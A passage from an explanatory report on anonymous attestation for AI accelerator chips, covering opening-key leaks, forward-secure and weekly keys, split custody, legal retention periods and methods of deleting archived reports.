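The first official deadline falls in the same month as the hypothetical fleet's first report. Otto reports that from 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use the quantum-resistant algorithms in CNSA 2.0, the NSA's approved list. A 2026 executive order brought forward the deadline for federal agencies to complete their transition, from 2035 to 2030, and Google's own target is 2029. According to Hurst, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with high-value data or critical systems to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031.

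Chips that enter service in January 2027 and run for six years would outlast all of these dates. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo expects many older systems to do the same. *Why The Post-Quantum Shift Could Leave Older IT Systems Behind* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as saying that some systems will be "fully operational—and utterly insecure" well past 2035.

The deadlines also set when an organisation must stop using old algorithms. This limits y in Mosca's inequality, the time migration takes, but leaves the organisation to determine x, the time its data must stay secure. A federal agency that signed its last pairing-based report at the end of 2029 would be on time. If that report had to stay anonymous for ten years, its anonymity would still depend on pairings until the end of 2039.

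The NSA advises owners to identify unpatchable equipment now and plan to replace it where necessary. It warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", so it wants buyers to put post-quantum requirements into their contracts. Hurst suggests asking the vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that checks the firmware. If the only way is to replace the board, the buyer can still choose another product.

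A contract that requires only CNSA 2.0 would not secure anonymous reports. According to Valsorda, the suite allows only ML-DSA and ML-KEM for general use, in their largest versions, and it contains no group signature. A chip could have an ML-DSA identity, boot with post-quantum firmware checks and still sign its anonymous reports with pairings if the buyer never asked about those reports. The NSA's advisory lists pairing-based cryptography among the algorithms to look for, so an American defence buyer should notice. A commercial buyer has no such rule and would have to specify the anonymous scheme separately, along with the memory to replace it and a tested procedure for re-enrolling the chips.

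## What if the opening key leaks years later?

An ordinary opening key never expires, so anyone who copies it can identify the signer of every report in the archive without breaking any cryptography. In the 2004 group signature scheme, the key is only 64 bytes on a modern curve. An opener can limit the damage by using a new key each week and erasing the old ones, but then it can't open older reports for a legitimate investigation.

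Even large technology companies lose long-lived keys. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of its signing keys to forge login tokens and read email at US government agencies. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, had planned to retire it in 2021. When the board reported in 2024, the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained it. Microsoft stopped the forgeries by making its systems reject the key. An opener can't fix a leak this way, because the old reports stay encrypted to the old key.

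A stolen opening key should not help anyone forge reports. The traceability property of Bellare and colleagues guarantees this for groups with a fixed membership. But for growing groups, Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, constructed a scheme that meets the usual definitions and still lets a dishonest opener produce valid signatures that belong to no one who ever joined. They also give a scheme that prevents this. Anyone running a fleet that adds chips over time should check that their scheme prevents it too, or a corrupt opener might invent reports from chips that don't exist.

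### Signing keys that expire

Most research on expiring keys in group signatures concerns the members' signing keys. Song introduced the idea in 2001 in *Practical Forward Secure Group Signature Schemes*, which divides the life of the group's public key into numbered epochs. At the end of each epoch, every member applies a one-way function to its signing key and erases the old version. The public key stays the same, and each signature includes its epoch number.

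In one of Song's schemes, the function squares part of the key modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, a value of 4 becomes 16 in the next epoch and 25 in the one after. Going back from 25 to 16 requires finding a square root modulo n, which is as hard as factoring n. Factoring is easy for 77 but infeasible when n is hundreds of digits long.

Without a forward-secure signing key, someone who extracts a chip's key can backdate reports, and a verifier can no longer trust the genuine old ones. *Forward-Secure Group Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a dishonest signer could exploit this by leaking its own key and claiming it was stolen. The owner of a chip that reported a forbidden job in 2029 could publish the chip's key in 2031 and claim that anyone might have written the report. A forward-secure key rules out this excuse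 because its 2031 version can't sign for 2029.

These schemes do little for anonymity if the opening key leaks. In Song's scheme, members update their keys, but the group manager's secret stays fixed and opens signatures from every epoch. Ling and colleagues built the first lattice version, which also updates only the members' keys and which they describe as not "truly practical". Its signature length grows roughly with log N + log T, where N is the number of members and T the number of epochs. For 100,000 chips, 313 weekly epochs would therefore make signatures about 50% longer.

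Song does improve anonymity when the manager expels a member. The manager can revoke a key from a chosen epoch onwards, and the member's earlier signatures stay anonymous to everyone except the manager, unlike in EPID.

No published group signature scheme appears to give the opener a forward-secure key. *Group Signatures with Designated Traceability over Openers' Attributes* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2023) describes a related design in which signers specify which attributes an opener must have to identify them. A fleet could treat each week as an attribute and issue 313 weekly opening keys. But the group manager also has a master key that can open every signature, and would have to erase it after issuing the weekly keys.

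### A tree of weekly keys

*A Forward-Secure Public-Key Encryption Scheme* (Canetti, Halevi and Katz, 2003) presented the first constructions of the encryption that such an opener needs. The sender encrypts with one fixed public key and the current epoch number, and the receiver replaces its secret key at the end of each epoch.

Canetti and colleagues define forward security through a game. The attacker chooses an epoch i and receives its secret key. The attacker also chooses an earlier epoch j and two messages, receives an encryption of one of them for epoch j, and has to guess which. The scheme is forward-secure if no efficient attacker guesses right with probability noticeably different from 1/2.

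Their construction arranges the epochs in a binary tree. Each node has its own secret key, from which the receiver can derive the keys of the two nodes below it but not the key of the node above. The table shows seven weeks in a tree of depth 2, with nodes 0 and 1 below the root, 00 and 01 below node 0, and 10 and 11 below node 1.

| Week | Node in use | Keys the opener holds | What the opener does at the end of the week |
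|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | root | Derives 0 and 1, erases root |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | Derives 00 and 01, erases 0 |
| 3 | 00 | 00, 01, 1 | Erases 00 |
| 4 | 01 | 01, 1 | Erases 01 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Derives 10 and 11, erases 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 10, 11 | Erases 10 |
| 7 | 11 | 11 | Erases 11 |

A thief who breaks in during week 5 finds only the key for node 1. The thief can use it to derive the keys for nodes 10 and 11, and so can open reports from weeks 5 to 7. Reports from the first four weeks used the keys for the root and nodes 0, 00 and 01, and the thief can't derive any of those from node 1's key.

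The derivation uses a pairing. The public key contains a group element g, the value Q = g^α for a secret number α, and a function H that turns a node's name into a group element. The root's secret is H(root)^α. To derive a child's secret from its parent's, the opener picks a random number ρ and computes

S_child = S_parent · H(child)^ρ.

It keeps g^ρ, which it needs for decryption, and erases ρ and S_parent. To recover S_parent, an attacker would have to divide out H(child)^ρ, and cryptographers know of no feasible way to compute H(child)^ρ from g^ρ and H(child) without solving a problem close to the discrete logarithm.

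The hypothetical fleet reports for 313 weeks. Giving each week its own leaf would require a tree of depth 9, which has 512 leaves. Canetti and colleagues also use the inner nodes, as in the table, so a depth of 8 with 511 nodes is enough. The opener then holds at most nine node keys at a time. On BLS12-381, each encrypted identity would take up to about a kilobyte, so the whole archive would take up to about 230 GB.

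To use the tree in a group signature, the chip would encrypt its credential for the current week and prove in zero knowledge that it had done so correctly. The tree scheme encrypts elements of the pairing's output group, but the credential A in the 2004 scheme belongs to an input group. The chip could instead encrypt e(A, g₂), which identifies A to anyone with the membership table. The combination would still need its own security proof.

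### 313 separate key pairs

A simpler method is to generate an independent key pair for each week, publish all the public keys, and erase each private key when it expires. Canetti and colleagues call this approach trivial because the keys take up N times as much space for N epochs.

Using a separate opening key for each of the 313 epochs would take little storage. In the 2004 scheme, a new opening key requires only new values of u, v and h, which take 144 bytes. All 313 public keys would fit in 45 KB and the private keys in 20 KB. The chips could keep their credentials, because A and s don't depend on u, v or h. Even if a lattice public key took 20 KB, all 313 would take only about 6 MB.

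A chip could store one hash of the list instead of the whole list, and download each week's key with nine more hashes that prove the key is on the list. This would also stop anyone from giving one owner's chips a special key that made their reports recognisable.

The tree is better if epochs are very short. With one-minute epochs, covering six years would take 3.2 million separate public keys, whereas a tree would need a depth of only 21. With weekly epochs, separate keys are better because they work with any encryption scheme, including a hybrid of two.

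With either method, the verifier must reject reports that use an earlier week's key. Otherwise a dishonest owner could modify a chip to encrypt its identity under an expired key, and the verifier would accept a report that nobody could open.

### What a leak exposes, and what investigators lose

Suppose the opener erases each week's key after 52 weeks, and a thief copies every key it still holds on the fleet's last day of reporting. The thief can open about 36 million of the 219 million reports, or one in six. The reports from the first five years stay closed. The opener erases its last key a year after the fleet stops reporting, so a thief who broke in during 2045 would find none. If the opener had used a single permanent key instead, that thief could open every report.

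A leak in the middle of the fleet's life is worse. To keep a year of old keys, the opener stores the tree's state from 52 weeks earlier, which also yields every later key. A thief who copied that state after three years could open the previous year's reports and, if nobody noticed the theft, those from the next three years, about 146 million reports in all. Preparing all 313 key pairs in advance and storing them together has the same weakness.

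The opener could avoid this by creating each key pair only when its week begins. The thief would then get the same 36 million reports as in a theft on the last day, since later keys would not exist yet. But every chip would need a new public key each week, with a signature showing that it came from the opener. A chip that lost contact would have to stop reporting or keep using an old key.

Erasing old keys also prevents investigators from opening old reports. If customs officers found a smuggled accelerator in 2032 and wanted to know who had it in 2029, the opener could no longer tell them from the archive. A longer retention period would help, but each extra week exposes another 700,000 reports to a thief. Keeping keys for three years would expose about 109 million reports at the end, half of the archive.

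To preserve some evidence without keeping the keys, the opener can open reports already under suspicion before deleting that week's key, and store only the results. Keeping the key for one report would leave the other 699,999 from that week exposed to a leak. This doesn't help with offences that nobody suspects until after the key is deleted, so the retention period should depend on how long violations usually take to come to light, and nobody has good data on that for AI chips.

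### Requiring a second party's approval

Another way to limit the damage from a leak is to divide the power to open reports between two organisations. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) adds an authority called the *admitter*. The admitter can't identify signers, but it can issue a token for a particular message. The opener needs both that token and its own key to identify who signed that message.

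Emura and colleagues give the example of a car park whose customers anonymously sign the date when they drive in. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter issues a token for that date, and the opener can identify everyone who entered that day. The opener learns nothing about the customers on other days.

The tokens come from *identity-based encryption*, in which any text can serve as a public key and the holder of a master secret can compute the matching private key. The signer encrypts its identity using the message as the public key, and the token is the private key for that message. Libert and Joye, in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, encrypt this ciphertext again under the opener's key. The opener decrypts the outer layer with its own key and the inner layer with the token. Libert and Joye prove that signatures stay anonymous against either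 authority acting alone.

A chip's report contains measurements and activity as well as a date, so a token for the whole report would cover only identical reports. The fleet's designers would have to use only the week as the public key, while the signature still covered the entire report. This change looks modest but would need a proof. The table shows what a thief could open with this change in place if the admitter had issued tokens for five of the 313 weeks.

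| What leaks | Reports the thief can open |
|---|---|
| The opener's key alone | None |
| The opener's key and the five tokens | 3.5 million |
| The admitter's master secret alone | None |
| The opener's key and the admitter's master secret | All 219 million |

The opener would probably store the tokens next to its key, so a thief who got one would usually get the other. Even so, the leak would expose less than 2 per cent of the archive.

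The admitter can also make the protection last. Emura and colleagues note that it can erase its master secret once it no longer expects to issue tokens, and that the opener can still use existing tokens. If the admitter did this in 2034, a leak of the opener's key in 2045 would still expose only those five weeks. Investigators could choose which weeks to keep open, whereas a fixed expiry date closes all weeks of the same age.

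However, each token unmasks the whole fleet for a week, so an inspector interested in one suspicious report would also learn which chip sent each of the other 699,999. Splitting the opening key among several openers, who must cooperate to open each signature, avoids this. Libert and Joye, like Emura and colleagues, consider this cumbersome when authorities have to open many signatures at once, as after a crime in a car park. An AI treaty inspector will more often want to open a few particular reports, so a split key seems more suitable.

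Message-dependent opening also makes signatures longer. The most compact scheme by Emura and colleagues builds on the 2004 group signature and takes about 455 bytes per signature, but only at 80-bit security, which is too low for a new fleet. Its security proof assumes that hash functions are perfectly random. The scheme by Libert and Joye doesn't need this assumption, but each signature would take about 58 KB in a fleet of 100,000 chips, or 13 TB for the whole archive. Both schemes use pairings. A lattice version also exists, but its signatures grow with the number of members.

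Emura and colleagues assume that someone honestly generates all the keys at the start. If one organisation set up the system and kept a copy of both secrets, it could open every report without asking anyone.

### Backups and secret copies

Any backup made before a key expires can undo the erasure. Suppose the opener prepares its keys in advance, erases them on schedule, and forgets about a backup from week 100. That backup contains the keys for weeks 49 to 313. Someone who found it in 2045 could open about 185 million reports, even though the opener's own computers would have held no keys for more than a decade. Canetti and colleagues note the same problem with email. A user who wants to read old messages has to store the first secret key on a secure device, and anyone who steals that key can read everything.

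Having no backups is risky too, because one failed device could make a year of reports impossible to open. The opener could instead split each weekly key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. A thief would need to steal three shares, and the key would survive the loss of two. At least three custodians would have to destroy their shares and any copies to erase the key.

Nobody outside can verify that an opener has destroyed an expired key. A copied key works as well as the original, and an opener could show inspectors an empty device while keeping the old keys somewhere else. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) proposes a system in which users can check afterwards whether the authority has traced them. Such a check could discourage an opener from unmasking chips without permission, but it would not prove that the opener had destroyed every copy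 of an expired key.

Two organisations with opposing interests could each hold a share of the key. In the 2004 scheme, they can split x₁ into two random shares that add up to it. Each organisation raises T₁ to the power of its own share, and they multiply the results to get T₁ˣ¹. In the earlier toy example, x₁ = 3 could be split into 9 and 5, since 9 + 5 = 14, which equals 3 modulo 11. The first report had T₁ = 3. Modulo 23, 3⁹ is 18 and 3⁵ is 13, and their product is 4, the same as 3³. They would split x₂ in the same way.

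Neither organisation sees the whole key if they also generate it jointly, and erasure works as long as one of them destroys its share. A state that doubts its treaty partner's promises could hold one share itself and, by destroying it, be sure that the key had expired. But the same state could refuse to help open a report that incriminated it, or destroy its share early. Adding a third custodian and letting any two open a report would prevent this veto, but then two of the three would have to destroy their shares for the key to expire.

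### Erased keys that an attacker can compute again

Erasing expired opening keys does not protect against someone who can compute discrete logarithms, because they can recover an expired key from its public key as easily as a current one.

The tree is especially vulnerable because an attacker needs to compute only one logarithm, that of Q with respect to g, to get α and with it the root's secret. The attacker can then derive the keys for all 313 weeks. With separate key pairs in the 2004 scheme, the attacker needs two logarithms for each week, or 626 in total.

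At the running times estimated for 256-bit curves, Google's design for a quantum computer would need 18 minutes to break the tree and about eight days to break the separate keys. IonQ's slower design would need 26 days for the tree and 44 years for the separate keys. Separate keys would give most weeks some extra protection against early, slow quantum computers. They would help much less against the number field sieve, because most of its computation only has to be done once for all the keys.

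A lattice public key also determines its private key. With separate lattice keys, the opener should generate a new public matrix each week, because an attacker might otherwise be able to reuse part of one week's work on the next. In a lattice version of the tree, solving the problem at the root would again open every week's attestations.

Chaum and van Heyst's one-time keys avoid this weakness, because no public key determines the opener's secret table.

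## How long should reports be kept, and does deletion work?

An attacker who recomputes an expired opening key can unmask the chip that sent a report only if they have a copy of that report. Deletion therefore protects anonymity well if an honest holder has the only copy, but it can't remove secret copies. It also destroys evidence that investigators may want years later.

### What investigators and owners want

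Chip smuggling can go undetected for years. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that large-scale smuggling of AI chips undermines US export controls. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule restricts chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. If an inspector first suspects such a data centre in 2031, archived reports may be the only independent record of how busy its chips were in 2028.

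The US government currently has five years to act against an export-control violation. The Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026) announces a bill to extend this to ten years, because investigators can run out of time to untangle shell companies and long-running schemes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44-to-0 vote for the bill in April. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Statute of Limitations Extension* (2026), a bill from August, also proposes ten years.

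Owners want the reports deleted as soon as possible. If the fleet used pairing-based signatures for all six years and every copy were deleted after 90 days, a break in the signature scheme could harm owners only until March 2033. Without deletion, reports that must stay secret for ten years would be at risk until January 2043.

One possible compromise is to delete each report when the limitation period ends. The government can no longer bring a case after that, so the report loses most of its value as legal evidence. Owners have good reason to want it deleted then, because it may still interest a treaty partner or an intelligence agency.

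### What existing law requires

No fleet produces anonymous chip reports yet, so no law sets a retention period for them. The closest rules are in BIS's *Part 762*, which covers exports from the United States. Anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export must keep the contracts, correspondence, financial records and other related records for five years. The period runs from the latest of several events, including the export and any known re-export or diversion. If a manufacturer exported a chip in January 2027 and learned that someone had diverted it in June 2030, it would have to keep the records until June 2035.

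These rules apply directly to the manufacturer's sales records, which connect a chip's serial number to its owner. They probably also apply to attestation reports that a foreign buyer must send as a condition of the sale, since those reports concern the export. They would not normally apply to reports from chips that an American company bought and runs in the United States. Even after the five years are over, if BIS or any other government agency has asked for a record, formally or informally, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. A single request for all reports from 2029 would block the deletion of 36.5 million reports from the hypothetical fleet.

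Sanctions law requires records to be kept for longer. In April 2024, Congress extended the limitation period for violations of two major sanctions statutes from five years to ten. The *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) of OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, then doubled the record-keeping period to match. OFAC guidance applies the longer limitation period to violations after 24 April 2019. These rules would apply to a chip sale that involved a sanctioned party, but not to chip reports in general. They do suggest that BIS might lengthen its own record-keeping period if Congress gives it a ten-year limitation period as well.

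A commenter on the OFAC rule pointed out that an EU anti-money-laundering directive requires banks to delete customer records after five years. OFAC acknowledged a "potential tension" but kept the ten-year requirement, saying that its enforcement guidelines already take conflicts of law into account. A fleet operator with chips in both the US and the EU could face a similar conflict.

A pending US bill, the Chip Security Act, would affect chips more directly. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip measures on 3 December. A version from June,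 the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end-user of every exported AI chip, and sets no date for deleting it. Its "attestations" are companies' statements that they can account for their chips, so it would not require chips to sign anything. But a thief with the record and the membership table could name the owners of exported chips without any sales records.

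The EU's AI Act is only an analogy for chip attestations, because its logging rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and an accelerator is not an AI system in this sense. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*), and the same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems (IAPP, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*). For stand-alone systems, most of the high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

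The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a maximum retention period instead of a minimum. Its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation covers only information about living people, so it excludes most reports about a company's chips, but it could apply if a report contained a technician's login or came from a machine that belonged to one person. It is still a useful model because its preamble says that a test of whether data are anonymous should consider technological developments as well as current technology. A treaty could use the same test for chip owners, and a pairing-based archive would then be hard to call anonymous.

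### What a break would expose

The table shows how many of the hypothetical fleet's reports would still exist at three possible dates for a break, assuming every holder deletes on time. The fleet sends its last report at the end of 2032.

| Retention period | Break at the end of 2032 | Break at the end of 2035 | Break at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 million | None | None |
| 2 years | 73 million | None | None |
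| 5 years | 183 million | 73 million | None |
| 10 years | 219 million | 219 million | 73 million |
| No limit | 219 million | 219 million | 219 million |

If reports are kept for five years, as in the export rules, a break at the end of 2032 would expose 83 per cent of everything the fleet ever reported. When reports are kept for a long time, deletion protects owners mainly after the chips have stopped reporting.

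A short retention period protects old secrets but not current ones. Suppose an owner used 8,000 chips for a 90-day training run in 2029. At the end of 2032, an archive that keeps reports for 90 days would contain no trace of the run. If the run instead took up the last 90 days of 2032, the archive would contain all 720,000 of its reports, and the attacker would learn as much about it as from an archive that never deleted reports.

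### What can replace a full report

A verifier that has checked a report may not need to keep all of it. It could keep a verdict, a count or a hash instead.

A *verdict* is a signed statement by the verifier that a report was valid and its contents met the rules. After signing the verdict, the verifier deletes the report and its signature. Nobody can identify a chip from a verdict that records only "passed", because the verdict contains nothing the chip computed. But nobody can repeat the check either to find out whether the verifier made a mistake or lied. Two verifiers with opposing interests could reduce this risk if each checked the report and signed the verdict before either deleted anything.

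A *count* combines a day's reports into a few totals, such as 99,640 valid reports, 61,200 busy chips and 12 chips with unknown firmware. Six years of totals would fit in a file smaller than a photograph. An inspector could compare them with declared sales or electricity use, but couldn't trace the 12 chips with unknown firmware. Totals can also reveal activity even if nobody breaks the cryptography. If the number of busy chips rises from 61,200 to 69,200 overnight, someone has probably started a job on 8,000 chips. The verifier could hide this by publishing only monthly averages or by rounding to the nearest 20,000.

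A *hash* lets the auditor check a particular report later without storing it. The owner keeps the original and gives the auditor its hash, which takes 32 bytes, or 7 GB for all 219 million reports. If the auditor later asks for the original, the auditor hashes it, compares the result with the stored hash and then checks the signature. The owner can't substitute a report forged after the signature scheme fails, because its hash wouldn't match the one the auditor already has. Cankaya's plan for treaty verification works similarly.

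The hash has to include something unpredictable. Suppose it covers only the date, one of 20 firmware versions and an activity level from 0 to 100. A thief could hash all 2,020 possible reports for a given day and find the match. Guessing becomes impractical, even for someone who can compute discrete logarithms, if the hash also covers either the signature, which depends on fresh random numbers, or a long random value that the owner keeps.

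An owner with something to hide may claim to have lost the original. The auditor can discourage this with random checks. If an owner has destroyed 5 per cent of its originals and the auditor asks for 100 at random, the chance that the owner can produce all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. But an owner who has destroyed a single incriminating report will almost certainly escape notice. The auditor must also know which owner to ask, so it has to file the hashes by owner, and anyone who steals that file learns how many chips each owner has. Owners could hide the numbers by padding their lists with random values, but they could then claim that a destroyed report was padding.

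| What the verifier or auditor keeps | What someone can check later | What a break could unmask |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The chip's signature and all contents | The chip behind every report |
| Verdict | That the verifier signed the verdict | Nothing, if the verdict contains no details |
| Daily count | Whether the totals fit other evidence | Nothing about single chips |
| Hash, with the original at the owner | The chip's signature and all contents, if the owner cooperates | Nothing from the hashes; the owner's chips if someone steals the originals |

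Originals stored by the owner add little risk, because anyone who steals them from the owner's computers already knows whose chips they describe.

A verifier can also use these records in sequence. It could keep full reports for 90 days, ask the opener to identify the senders of any suspicious ones, and then keep only hashes until the limitation period ends. A break at the end of 2032 would then expose 9 million of the reports in the verifier's archive, and an inspector in 2036 could still demand an original report from 2029. This seems the best compromise for most fleets, though investigators would have to accept that an owner can refuse to cooperate.

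### Deletion by destroying a key

Reliably deleting a large archive is hard, because its data are spread over many drives and backups. Solid-state drives make this worse by writing new data to fresh memory cells and leaving the old contents in place for a while. A holder can avoid the problem by deleting a key instead:

1. Each day, the holder generates a random 256-bit key and stores it in a tamper-resistant device that makes no backups.
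2. It encrypts that day's 100,000 reports under the key before writing them to disk.
3. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key. Every encrypted copy of that day's reports becomes unreadable at once, including copies in backups and copies that a thief took earlier.

All 2,190 keys together take up 70 KB, while the archive takes up 17 TB with the smallest lattice group signatures.

This method protects deleted reports only until someone breaks the cipher. If that happens in 2045, anyone who copied the encrypted archive in 2030 can read the deleted reports. But to identify a chip, they would have to break the signature scheme as well. The best known quantum attack on a cipher with a 256-bit key is Lov Grover's general search algorithm, which still takes about 2^128 steps.

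The holder can lose this second layer of protection by sending the daily keys to another data centre over a connection protected by elliptic curves. An attack that breaks elliptic curves could then defeat both the encryption and a pairing-based signature. Deriving all the daily keys from one permanent master key would also be a mistake, because anyone with a copy of the master key could recreate every daily key.

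The deletion would be secure against unlimited computing power only if the key were random and as long as the data. The holder would then have to destroy as much key material as it had data.

### Backups, thefts and dishonest holders

Ordinary backups can lengthen a retention period. Suppose the holder deletes reports after 90 days but keeps each weekly backup for a year. Some reports are already 90 days old when the holder backs them up, so they survive for 455 days. A break at the end of 2032 would then expose about 45.5 million reports instead of 9 million. Destroying daily keys solves this problem if the backups contain only the encrypted reports.

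Repeated thefts are harder to defend against. A thief who copies a readable 90-day archive once a year collects 54 million reports in six years. Twenty-five well-timed thefts would yield all 219 million. Encryption doesn't help if the thief can use the holder's computers, because those computers can decrypt every report that has not yet expired.

A dishonest holder can copy each report when it arrives and delete the official version on schedule. As with expired opening keys, no inspection can rule out another copy. Contract penalties may deter a company, since its employees could report the violation, but they will hardly deter a hostile government that runs the verification itself. An owner dealing with such a government should assume it will keep every report forever, and should hand over only hashes where the treaty allows it.

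### Deletion from append-only logs

Append-only logs let an auditor check that nobody has removed or changed an old record. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. Each new entry includes a hash of everything before it, so a change to an old entry would alter every later hash, and outsiders who had saved a recent hash would notice.

BIS export rules also require a company that stores digital copies of its records in place of the originals to use a system in which nobody can alter what was first recorded. Keeping full reports in a log therefore conflicts with deleting them. If outsiders also keep complete copies to check the log, the operator can't delete anything.

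The operator can resolve most of this conflict by putting only hashes in the log. If R is the n-th report and r is a random value, the state of the log after that entry is

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, H(R, r)),

where H is a hash function. The operator stores R and r elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it deletes both and leaves the inner hash H(R, r) in the log. Anyone can still recompute the whole chain from the inner hashes and confirm that no entry is missing. The random value prevents an attacker from guessing the report's contents from the hash.

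The order of the entries can still reveal how many chips an owner has. If one owner's 8,000 chips always report together at six in the morning, their hashes will form a block in the log whose size anyone can see. To prevent this, the operator should collect a whole day's reports and shuffle them before adding the hashes.

### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum states allow a proof of deletion that ordinary data can't provide, because no one can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally disturbs it. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this to design an encryption scheme in which the holder of a ciphertext can prove they deleted it.

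Their method can be described with polarised photons. The sender prepares a row of photons, each representing a 0 or a 1. Some carry their bit in horizontal or vertical polarisation, and the others in one of the two diagonal directions. The sender doesn't reveal which are which. It uses the bits on the horizontal and vertical photons to mask the message, and keeps the bits on the diagonal ones for checking.

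To delete the message, the holder measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. This gives the correct bits for the check photons but random ones for the rest, which destroys the mask. If the holder instead measured every photon horizontally and vertically to save the mask, each check photon would give the wrong answer half the time. With 40 check photons, this cheat would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. The sender computes the mask from all the other photons together, so secretly measuring a few of them is useless. After a successful deletion, even someone who obtains the decryption key learns nothing about the message.

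Later work extended the idea to public-key encryption. In principle, a chip could use this kind of encryption to encrypt its identity for the opener. The holder could then delete the encrypted identity and send the owner a certificate of deletion. After that, the identity could not be recovered, even if the opening key leaked or computing advanced.

This is not yet practical for an AI chip fleet. Accelerators can't produce quantum states, and ordinary networks can't carry them. The holder would also have to store the states for the whole retention period, but laboratory memories have held single quantum states for hours. Storing them for 90 days would probably require extensive error correction, which uses much of the same hardware as a quantum computer that could break pairings. There is also no practical way for a chip to prove to the verifier that a quantum ciphertext contains the identity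 in its certificate. Even with these problems solved, the guarantee would cover only data the holder has not yet read. The verifier has to read some of the report to check it, such as the firmware measurements, and can copy whatever it reads.

### Deleting the membership table first

Even if the issuer can't delete reports, it can make them harder to trace to a named chip by destroying the membership table. An attacker who breaks the 2004 group signature still needs that table to name chips. The table is small and often only one organisation has it, so it is much easier to destroy than an archive with many holders. Without it, the attacker could still link reports and might recognise a large cluster, but a single chip among thousands with similar histories would probably stay anonymous.

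If the issuer deleted the whole table while the fleet was in service, the opener could no longer identify any chip. The issuer could instead start by deleting the entries for chips that have left service. Suppose 30,000 of the chips are retired at the end of 2029. Deleting their entries, less than two megabytes of data, would separate almost 33 million reports from the chips' serial numbers. The opener could still identify all the chips that remained in use.

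Deleting the entries of scrapped chips would also help smugglers. An owner could declare 500 accelerators scrapped, wait for the issuer to delete their entries, and sell them abroad. If inspectors later found one, they could no longer ask the opener for its earlier reports, though they might recover its credential from the chip. The issuer should therefore either ask for proof that a chip has been physically destroyed before deleting its entry or wait until the limitation period has passed.

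Export rules may require a manufacturer to wait five years before deleting the table entries that connect exported chips to their credentials. BIS expressly lists serial numbers only for firearms, but such a table might count as one of the "other records" pertaining to the sale. The manufacturer would need legal advice before deleting entries sooner.

How much deletion achieves depends on the scheme. It makes signatures anonymous forever if they use the one-time keys of Chaum and van Heyst. In the original DAA, the issuer would have to delete the enrolment pseudonyms it stored. In the pairing-based EPID with masked enrolment, the issuer has nothing to delete.
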